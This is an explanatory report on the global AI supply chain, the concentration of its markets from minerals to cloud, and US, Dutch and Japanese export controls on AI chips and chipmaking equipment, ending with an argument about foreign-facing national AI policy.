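# Export controls and supply-chain vulnerabilities in global AI trade: the strategic case for foreign-facing AI policy

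## What AI depends on and who supplies it

Foreign-facing AI policy is the part of a country's artificial intelligence (AI) policy that concerns what it buys from, sells to and withholds from other countries. The name is descriptive and not an established term. Export controls, the best-known instrument, forbid firms to send certain goods abroad or require them to apply for a permit first. Foreign-facing policy also includes agreements with allies over minerals and chips, campaigns to sell a country's AI products abroad, and decisions about whose cloud services a ministry may use.

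Domestic AI policy covers the rest: safety rules for models, worker training, adoption by firms and public offices, and research funding. Some policies are both domestic and foreign-facing. For example, the US government offered the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC up to $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona, and *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes the deal as part of a wider effort to reduce the risk of relying on Taiwan.

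Critics argue that governments focus too much on the domestic half of AI policy. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues on economic grounds that scholars and competition authorities study the firms that make AI models, while the markets dominated by a single firm or state are much further up the supply chain, in chipmaking and minerals. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, defines the AI supply chain as the physical and virtual resources used to develop and deploy AI models, including raw materials and manufacturing capacity. Brackett wants the US government to state which of these components each of its AI programmes addresses. The definition has to be narrow enough to set priorities without missing risks. Brackett thinks officials have so far focused disproportionately on the most advanced graphics chips.

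### From ore to model

The supply chain is easiest to follow through one product, the B200, which is an AI chip, a processor for training or running AI models. The American firm Nvidia designs it, and other companies manufacture it. *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, packaging failures about another $1,000, and the silicon that does the computing only $900. The chip reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

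The AI supply chain starts with mines and refineries. Smelters make silicon from quartz, and China accounts for 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal, by Akimitsu's figures; five firms supply 90 per cent of the wafers on which chipmakers print circuits. China also produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which AI systems need mainly for the parts around the chip. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) study *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) lists power converters, radio amplifiers and lasers among gallium's chief uses. Indium is used in the optical links that carry data inside data centres. USGS's *Indium* (2026) puts China's refinery output at 760 tonnes in 2025, against 180 for South Korea, the next largest producer. Data centres and the grid that powers them need copper, and the wind turbines and batteries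 that increasingly feed that grid need rare-earth magnets and graphite.

Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with specialised design software. Three firms (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) hold 74 per cent of the market for this software. TSMC then prints the circuits on silicon. The machines that print the finest lines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. ASML needs American components to build them. Späth reports that former ASML engineers have built an EUV machine in Shenzhen, though it was unclear in June 2026 whether it fully worked.

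Akimitsu places 92 per cent of leading-edge chip production in Taiwan, while Späth attributes the same share to TSMC. Both figures come from 2021 publications, and they are no longer interchangeable now that TSMC is building plants abroad. Epoch AI more recently estimated TSMC's share of advanced production at about 90 per cent. The company's most advanced processes remain in Taiwan, so the supply of AI chips depends on peace in the Taiwan Strait.

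Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of this memory. TSMC also holds about 90 per cent of the market for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor on one base. If a package fails its test, the memory and processor inside are scrapped with it. Epoch AI allows for a failure rate between 5 and 35 per cent.

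A supplier can dominate a stage of chip production without that stage being in shortage. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging held back chip output. TSMC is just as dominant in fabrication, but AI firms still had some room to bid wafers away from other buyers.

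The finished chips go into data centres, where the tightest limit is often the electricity grid. The wait to connect a new American power plant to the grid is typically about five years, according to Akimitsu. This delay comes from domestic power lines and permits, so foreign suppliers can neither shorten nor lengthen it.

Many users of AI chips rent computing power, or compute, from a cloud provider instead of owning the chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon held 26 per cent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to Synergy, a market researcher cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, held 4 per cent. Spending across the market that quarter was $168 billion.

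The model is the last step in the chain. American and Chinese organisations released 147 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025. Counting suppliers one step at a time misses the power of firms that operate at several steps. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs the third-largest cloud and trains its own models. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a firm in this position can reserve scarce processors for itself, draw developers in with cloud credits and compete with its own customers.

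### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu puts these markets on a common scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust authorities use when they judge mergers. The recipe is to square each supplier's share of the market and add up the squares:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is a share between 0 and 1. If shares are given in per cent, the factor of 10,000 is not needed. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. American agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500.

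HBM makes a convenient worked example. The shares that Counterpoint Research (2026) publishes for the last quarter of 2025 are 57 per cent for SK Hynix, 22 for Samsung and 21 for Micron:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

This matches Akimitsu's figure exactly and is equivalent to a market of about 2.4 equal-sized firms. The market has since become slightly less concentrated. In the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 50, 33 and 18 percent (they sum to 101 because of rounding), which gave an index of about 3,913. A year earlier, shares of 64, 15 and 21 percent gave an index of 4,762.

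Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud is the sum of the squared market shares of the three largest providers, 29, 20 and 13 per cent, as reported in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It omits smaller providers, as Akimitsu's other indices do wherever a source groups them together, so each of these indices is a lower bound. The newest cloud shares lower the figure to 1,293.

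Akimitsu's results, from the least concentrated step to the most, are as follows.

| Step | Index counts | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | firms | 19% | 1,149 |
| Copper mining | countries | Chile, 23% | 1,206 |
| Cloud services | firms | top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Design software | firms | top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| Copper refining | countries | China, 48% | 2,584 |
| High-bandwidth memory | firms | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 |
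| Cobalt refining | countries | China, 79% | 6,241 |
| Silicon metal | countries | China, 87% | 7,590 |
| Advanced packaging | firms | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | countries | China, 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | countries | China, 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | countries | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | firms | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

Akimitsu interprets these numbers as showing that concentration is modest near the user and rises towards the raw materials. This pattern fits models, cloud and most minerals, but not every step. Copper mining, at the bottom of the chain, scores about as low as model usage, and the highest index is for a machine maker in the middle. Some of the indices also carry less information than they seem to, because they are just one share squared. The 8,100 for packaging is 90 squared, and the 8,649 for graphite is 93 squared.

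The quality of the data also varies. The shares for mineral production are based on official statistics, but those for memory, packaging and cloud are estimates by market trackers. For several important steps, including AI chips, where one firm holds about 86 per cent, Akimitsu gives only a leading share and no index. The figure for models uses data as of 20 July 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. These data exclude people's use of chatbots through the makers' own apps. Still, the low score for models does not depend on this source alone, because a count of the organisations that develop frontier models gives an even lower index, about 490 in 2025.

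Mixing firms and countries is a more serious problem. An index by country treats all Chinese refineries as a single supplier, which is appropriate for assessing the risk of an export ban from Beijing but not for assessing whether refineries compete on price. Akimitsu shows how much this choice matters for AI models. When models are counted by the developer's country, the index jumps to 5,539 in 2026, though that figure is based on only 23 models. The 2025 shares, 48 per cent for China and 41 per cent for the United States, are more reliable and give an index of about 4,000.

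Concentration can also be measured by country elsewhere in the chain. American companies hold at least 74 per cent of the cloud market in Haranas's list, which alone adds 5,476 to a country index. Two South Korean firms sell 83 per cent of HBM, and the country index there is about 7,200. Counted by the supplier's home country, concentration varies much less along the chain than when counted by company, from roughly 4,000 for models to 10,000 for lithography, and cloud and models rise well above the 1,800 mark. This count is more useful to a government that worries about foreign dependence. It supports Akimitsu's view that antitrust law cannot reach much of the problem, but it also means that a country without large cloud and model firms of its own is heavily dependent at the user's end of the chain.

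### Higher prices or lost supply

A dominant supplier can charge more or stop delivering. How much a higher price hurts depends on the input's share of the product's cost. Let C be the cost of making one unit of the product, p the price of the input and x the amount of it that each unit needs. The input's cost share is θ = p·x / C, and Akimitsu uses a standard result:

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

When the input's price rises by 1 per cent, the product's cost rises by θ per cent. With a fixed recipe, this is because only the p·x part of the cost grows. If the producer can adjust the recipe, the result still holds for small price changes, but it overstates the cost increase for large ones because the producer will use less of the more expensive input.

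High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for $2,900 of the $6,400 cost of making a B200 chip, or about 45 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the price of HBM therefore adds $290, or 4.5 per cent, to the cost of the chip, and a doubling raises that cost to $9,300. The true increase would be somewhat larger, because the memory lost in failed packages would also be more expensive. Chip costs are also becoming more exposed to memory prices. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52 per cent of component spending in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025 across the AI chips of four large designers.

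Gallium is the opposite case. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, the Geological Survey's annual data sheet, gives an average import value of $580 per kilogram for 2025, or 58 cents a gram. If one B200, together with its share of the surrounding power and optical equipment, needed a whole gram, which is probably far too much, gallium's share of the cost would be 0.58 / 6,400, or about 0.00009. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium would add $5.22, less than a tenth of one per cent. But without gallium, nobody can make the parts that need it at any price. This is why Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such minerals is the loss of supply and not the price.

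In 2025 the United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal and $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers. Using its model, the US Geological Survey estimates that a complete stop to China's net exports of gallium would lower American GDP by $3.1 billion, within a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. That loss is more than twenty times the value of the imports, but only about 0.01 per cent of American output. The model does not estimate the effect on data centres separately.

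China's ban on gallium exports to the United States was also a partial test of a supply cutoff. It began in December 2024 and was suspended in November 2025; Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027. Yet American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to an estimated 25,000 kilograms, at a unit value about 30 per cent higher. Since almost no one outside China makes primary gallium, much of this metal presumably came through third countries or from their stocks. A ban that other countries helped to enforce would be harder on American users, who hold only about nine weeks' consumption in stock.

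Akimitsu goes too far in extending the conclusion to the whole chain. HBM makes up nearly half of a chip's production cost and was scarce in 2025, so its buyers face both price rises and shortages. Data centres might not bear the full price rise, however. An extra $2,900 is 7 to 10 per cent of the price of a chip that sells for $30,000 to $40,000, and Nvidia could absorb that because its margin on the chip is around 80 per cent by Epoch AI's estimate.

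How long a lost supply stays lost depends on whether the ore is scarce or only the refineries are. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu finds concentration lowest in the ground and higher at the mine, and wherever there are refining figures they are higher again. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves, mines 78 per cent of the graphite and processes 93 per cent. It has barely any cobalt ore and refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Rare earths follow the same pattern, with 52 per cent of reserves, 69 per cent of mining and 90 per cent of processing. (Späth's figure of about 70 per cent for China's share of rare-earth deposits seems to be the mining share.)

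Gallium has no ore of its own, so refiners recover it mostly as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material of aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016, when Chinese producers undercut them. Schnebele estimates that these and a few other countries still have idle capacity of about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States consumes. However, the Geological Survey's 2024 study found it unclear how soon such plants could restart.

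Akimitsu infers that governments can change most of this concentration, since people created it. For gallium, the remedy is to install recovery equipment at existing alumina plants. For graphite, it is to build new refineries, which private firms are unlikely to do without a guaranteed buyer or a price floor, because the dominant producer can undercut them until they fail. The hard cases are cobalt ore and the processing of tungsten and rare earths. Half of cobalt ore lies in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and substitutes for tungsten and rare earths perform badly. A magnet without rare earths, for example, has roughly a tenth of the strength of a neodymium one. Akimitsu recommends stockpiles for these hard cases, because a new mine can take a decade or more to open.

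## How export controls on AI work

A strong position in this supply chain is useful to a government only if it can legally stop private firms from selling. In the United States, that authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and grants or refuses licences. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites the main powers the Act confers. BIS may regulate exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It may list foreign persons and end uses that it considers a threat to national security, and restrict what reaches them. It may also put a rule into force without publishing a draft first.

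The main AI chip rules since 2022 have been "interim final rules", which regulators issue before taking comments and which bind firms immediately or within months. Regulators move quickly because buyers who saw a draft could stock up before it took effect.

### Items, places, users and uses

An exporter begins with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that mostly have both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for AI chips like Nvidia's H100 and 4A090 for servers that contain them. For most entries, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, so BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The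 chip rules usually name Macau alongside D:5 and treat Hong Kong as part of China.

The identity of the buyer can also trigger a licence requirement. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals, most of which cannot receive any American goods without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and BIS added 140 names in December 2024 (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). But a listed company can still buy through another company it owns. BIS tried to stop this in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to firms at least half-owned by listed ones. It suspended that rule about six weeks later, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

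BIS controls some shipments based on how the goods will be used. A product that would otherwise not need a licence requires one if the exporter knows it will be used in an advanced chip plant in China, for example. Exporters count as knowing if they are aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately avoid finding out. American citizens and residents also need a licence to help such a plant make advanced chips, even if they handle no American goods.

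When an exporter applies for a licence, BIS follows a published review policy, ranging from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore open or close a trade by changing the policy, without changing the Control List. In January 2026, for example, it moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, so called because the requirement applies once BIS has informed the company. Nvidia and AMD received such letters about their best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before BIS published a general rule. Nvidia received another about its H20 chip in April 2025. A letter takes effect faster than a rule, but it does not bind competitors that have not received one, and foreign customers cannot look it up.

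### How American law reaches foreign factories

Most AI chips sold to foreign buyers never pass through the United States, because Asian firms make them and build them into servers. A law that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss nearly all of this trade, so BIS also claims authority over some foreign-made goods.

Under one test, the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product comes under US controls if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few countries such as Iran. Suppose a Dutch machine costs $50 million and contains $10 million of controlled American parts. The American share is 20 per cent, so this test would not stop its maker from shipping it to China. For some products BIS has set the limit at zero, so a single controlled component brings them under US controls.

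The foreign direct product rule applies to a product because of how it was made, regardless of what it contains. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* includes a version for AI chips. Under this version, a foreign-made chip is subject to US controls if it meets a technical description and its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment derives from them. TSMC meets the condition on how chips are made because it uses American machines, and its customers use the design software discussed in the previous section.

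Combined with the Entity List, the foreign direct product rule can cut a Chinese chip designer off from foreign factories. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes an example from October 2023, when BIS put the Chinese designers Biren and Moore Threads on the list with a note that invokes the rule. A Taiwanese factory then needed an American licence to make chips for them, although neither the factory nor its customer was American.

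BIS has few direct means of punishing a Taiwanese or Korean company that ignores the rule, but it can restrict the company's access to American supplies by putting it on the Entity List. A chipmaker cannot run for long without American machines, software and spare parts.

### Measuring a chip

BIS needs a number that separates chips for AI from chips for games or office computers. Since October 2023 it has used total processing performance (TPP), which it introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

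TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. The formula includes it because a chip can usually process shorter numbers faster, so a plain count of operations would give higher scores at low precision. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

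An H100 can perform about 494.7 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, and the result is the same. (Nvidia's headline speeds are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip half of the numbers as zeros. BIS does not count this shortcut.)

The 2023 rule requires a licence for data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The H100 is at 3.3 times that threshold. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has a density of about 19. Without the density test, a designer could replace one large processor with several small ones that each stayed below 4,800, and the buyer could connect them.

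Total processing performance (TPP) leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of only 2,368 but more memory bandwidth than the H100. The January 2026 policy for China therefore caps both, with a TPP limit of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### From the first chip rule to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued its first general AI chip rule, which extended the requirement in the Nvidia and AMD letters to every supplier. The rule applied to every buyer in China, since a control on named military users is easy to evade through a civilian front company. It covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers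 the A800, a version of the A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 under control, and added tests of TPP and performance density. Under the first rule, chips could still reach China through third countries, so BIS extended the licence requirement to further country groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies could also buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries, so from 17 November 2023 exporters needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever it operated.

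China could still buy inputs for making its own AI chips. BIS therefore issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024), which added high-bandwidth memory to the Control List and claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The memory control depends on the foreign direct product rule because most of the supply is South Korean.

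Factories outside China were another way around the controls. In 2024 TSMC found that silicon it had made for another customer had ended up in a Huawei processor. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. It can do so, for instance, if BIS has approved the chip's designer or if a trusted packaging firm certifies that the chip has too few transistors to be a controlled AI chip.

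The most ambitious rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. At the time, most countries outside the controlled groups could still import AI chips without a licence, and BIS had no way to limit how many accumulated there or were sent on to other countries. The rule would have required a licence for AI chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, the first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close allies, which faced few restrictions. The third tier, Macau and the D:5 countries, could not import AI chips. All other countries were in the second tier.

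Each second-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which matches the H100:

790,000,000 / 15,800 = 50,000

A country could double its cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. A single company could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap.

The Diffusion Rule also covered trained models. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model without repeating the training that the chip controls are meant to prevent. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models, whose developers have already published the file.

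Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That week, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. When reports later suggested that the rule might return, the Commerce Department called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration has still imposed many of the same security and customer checks through individual licences, including on chips for the Middle East. A government therefore has to negotiate to find out what its firms can buy, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have given it a published quota.

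The announcement also accidentally made it unclear whether a 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph containing that requirement, and BIS had now stopped enforcing the new version. BIS did not confirm that the requirement still applied until it issued guidance on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the requirement as having remained in force since 2023, but for a year sellers could plausibly have read the rules otherwise. The news outlet NTD, in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in that time. BIS did not try to recover them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for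 Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that legitimate data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to 2009, when BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy H100s and rent them to a company in Beijing that was not allowed to own them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) describes remote access as a "path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

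BIS acted against such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. (The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, in line with an executive order.) It requires a licence for the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data centre that will give companies from D:5 or Macau access to a "significant" volume of computing power. The nationality of the ultimate parent counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will decide applications case by case.

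Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough to reach it. The threshold is less than half the combined TPP of the 1,700 H100s that one company could have imported without a licence under the Diffusion Rule.

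The limit is also far below what a company needs to train a leading model. If 760 H100s run continuously at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, together they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify the most powerful models. The limit therefore keeps Chinese firms from training frontier models abroad, and it also restricts them in training smaller models and in running finished ones for large numbers of users. BIS gives both training and running models as targets of the limit.

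The limit treats "linked data centers" as one, to stop customers from staying below the threshold by spreading their work over several sites. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The provision should catch most attempts to train one large model across several sites, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model is easier to divide, so a Chinese company could in principle serve its users from many small, unconnected data centres under different owners, each below the limit. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects for industry comments.

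The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after it has received its chips, even if its operator took no part in the original sale. The rule has no *de minimis* level, so a supplier cannot avoid it by building American chips into a foreign-made server. However, BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. This exemption will be hard to enforce because the chips that rank videos can often train language models too.

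Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This unusual sanction reflects a legal difficulty. Many operators had bought their chips lawfully, and BIS had said in its own opinions that renting out computing power was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "significant but contestable". But an operator that expects to need new American chips every year or two may give up its Chinese customers without waiting for a court to decide.

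The new control doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, because it requires a licence only for an export or a transfer abroad. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, aims to bring certain kinds of foreign access to computing power in the United States under export control law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

The rule's other main part now requires exporters to get a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up with buyers who could not have obtained a licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status under its controls for governments that tolerate evasion. Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their links with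 the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials, as Ang reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026).

Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, do not need this licence for the five countries. In return, suppliers must report the transactions, monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon or Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise. It also gives them a commercial advantage in a cloud market they already dominate and leaves the host country with less control over its own computing power. American operators are still subject to the control on renting to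 Chinese customers.

At the same time, BIS tightened its checks on chip factories. Designers from places where AI chip exports require a licence now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that their advanced chips are controlled. Otherwise, a Chinese designer could have used an office in a third country to order chips that it could not import into China.

The November rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it. It removed the country caps and the control on model weights, although the government can still act on particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Without it, requiring a licence for chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Brazil would have been harder.

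It is less clear how BIS will apply all this. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a thing. BIS must still handle the licence applications. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, a month before the first deadline for existing data centres.

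### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The United States can control AI chips largely alone because American companies design most of them. It has less control over chipmaking machines, because a modern plant needs equipment for printing, etching, depositing and inspecting layers of material, and the leading suppliers are American, Dutch and Japanese. When BIS restricted sales of American machines to advanced Chinese plants in October 2022, neither the Netherlands nor Japan had matching rules. A Chinese plant that could no longer buy etching machines from Lam Research of California could try Japan's Tokyo Electron instead. If Tokyo Electron made the sale, the American rule would have lost Lam a customer's order without keeping the equipment out of China.

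A chip plant needs every type of machine, so an embargo works if it completely cuts off even one essential type. How many governments have to agree depends on who makes that type. An embargo on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines requires only the Netherlands, which has not allowed ASML to ship any of them to China. The older deep ultraviolet machines come from ASML and Nikon of Japan, so the Dutch and Japanese governments both have to block exports. An embargo on etching machines requires at least the United States and Japan.

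In July 2023, Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Its rule does not name China, but exports to a list of friendly countries face lighter procedures. In September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring licences to export ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Both governments apply their own laws and decide on licence applications themselves, so American officials cannot simply refuse a sale by ASML or Tokyo Electron.

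The United States can press other countries to control exports by restricting foreign-made goods that contain American parts. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) set the *de minimis* level, the share of American content above which such goods need an American licence, at zero for certain deep ultraviolet machines bound for advanced chip production in China. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the company needed an American licence to ship these models even though Dutch rules did not yet cover them. BIS exempted machines from any country that put them on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024 and took over the licensing decisions from the United States.

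BIS used a similar arrangement in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries. The exemption gives allies an incentive to keep comparable controls, since they would otherwise risk losing authority over their own companies' exports. It also makes American policy depend on how strictly those allies grant licences. Their firms have more to lose, because China is one of the largest markets for both ASML and Tokyo Electron, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a company like Nvidia whose lead the controls would protect.

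## The case for foreign-facing AI policy

Critics who want governments to pay more attention to foreign supplies of AI rely on an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. A country's AI capability rests on imported inputs.
2. Some of these inputs have no quick substitute.
3. The governments of the supplying countries can withhold them.
4. Most national AI policies do not plan for this.
5. So they should.

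The supply chain described above supports the claims about imports and substitutes, and the American, Dutch and Japanese licensing rules show that governments can stop sales. The claim about national policies is less certain. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that planning costs less than the losses it prevents. A government that knows a supplier might cut it off could still reasonably do nothing if the risk is small or protection is expensive.

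### What national AI strategies plan for

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and territories and found 95 published national AI strategies. They coded 74 of these by their goals, methods and principles. Of the 74, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical use of AI. Both are mainly domestic concerns, which fits the critics' complaint but does not prove it. Faveri and Bhasin were examining whether strategies are becoming more alike, and a strategy that supports research may also deal with foreign supply. They also report that governments give more weight to access to compute in their second-generation plans.

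*Strategic AI Governance* (2024) used text-analysis software to map the concepts in leading countries' strategies. The main themes were AI, data, technology and government. Computing appeared where the AI and technology themes overlap, in connection with having world-class systems. The map can show that governments write about computing, but not whether they have considered who supplies it.

Some governments were worried about their supply of compute well before the latest plans. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes growing interest in the vulnerabilities of relying on foreign compute, and extensive debate in Britain, France and Germany about "sovereign capability". The OECD had a group working on access to compute, but most of the activity came from a handful of countries.

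Many more countries have an AI strategy than have data centres for AI. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) covers nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training models. So at least 62 of the 95 governments with a published strategy have no region with AI chips from these providers on their territory.

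These counts are evidence of dependence rather than of bad planning. They leave out national supercomputers and private data centres, and a small country may be better off renting compute than building it. The World Bank notes that compute is easy to trade across borders and advises governments to weigh the costs of domestic data centres against the benefits. It also estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports, so most countries that rent compute rent it from American firms.

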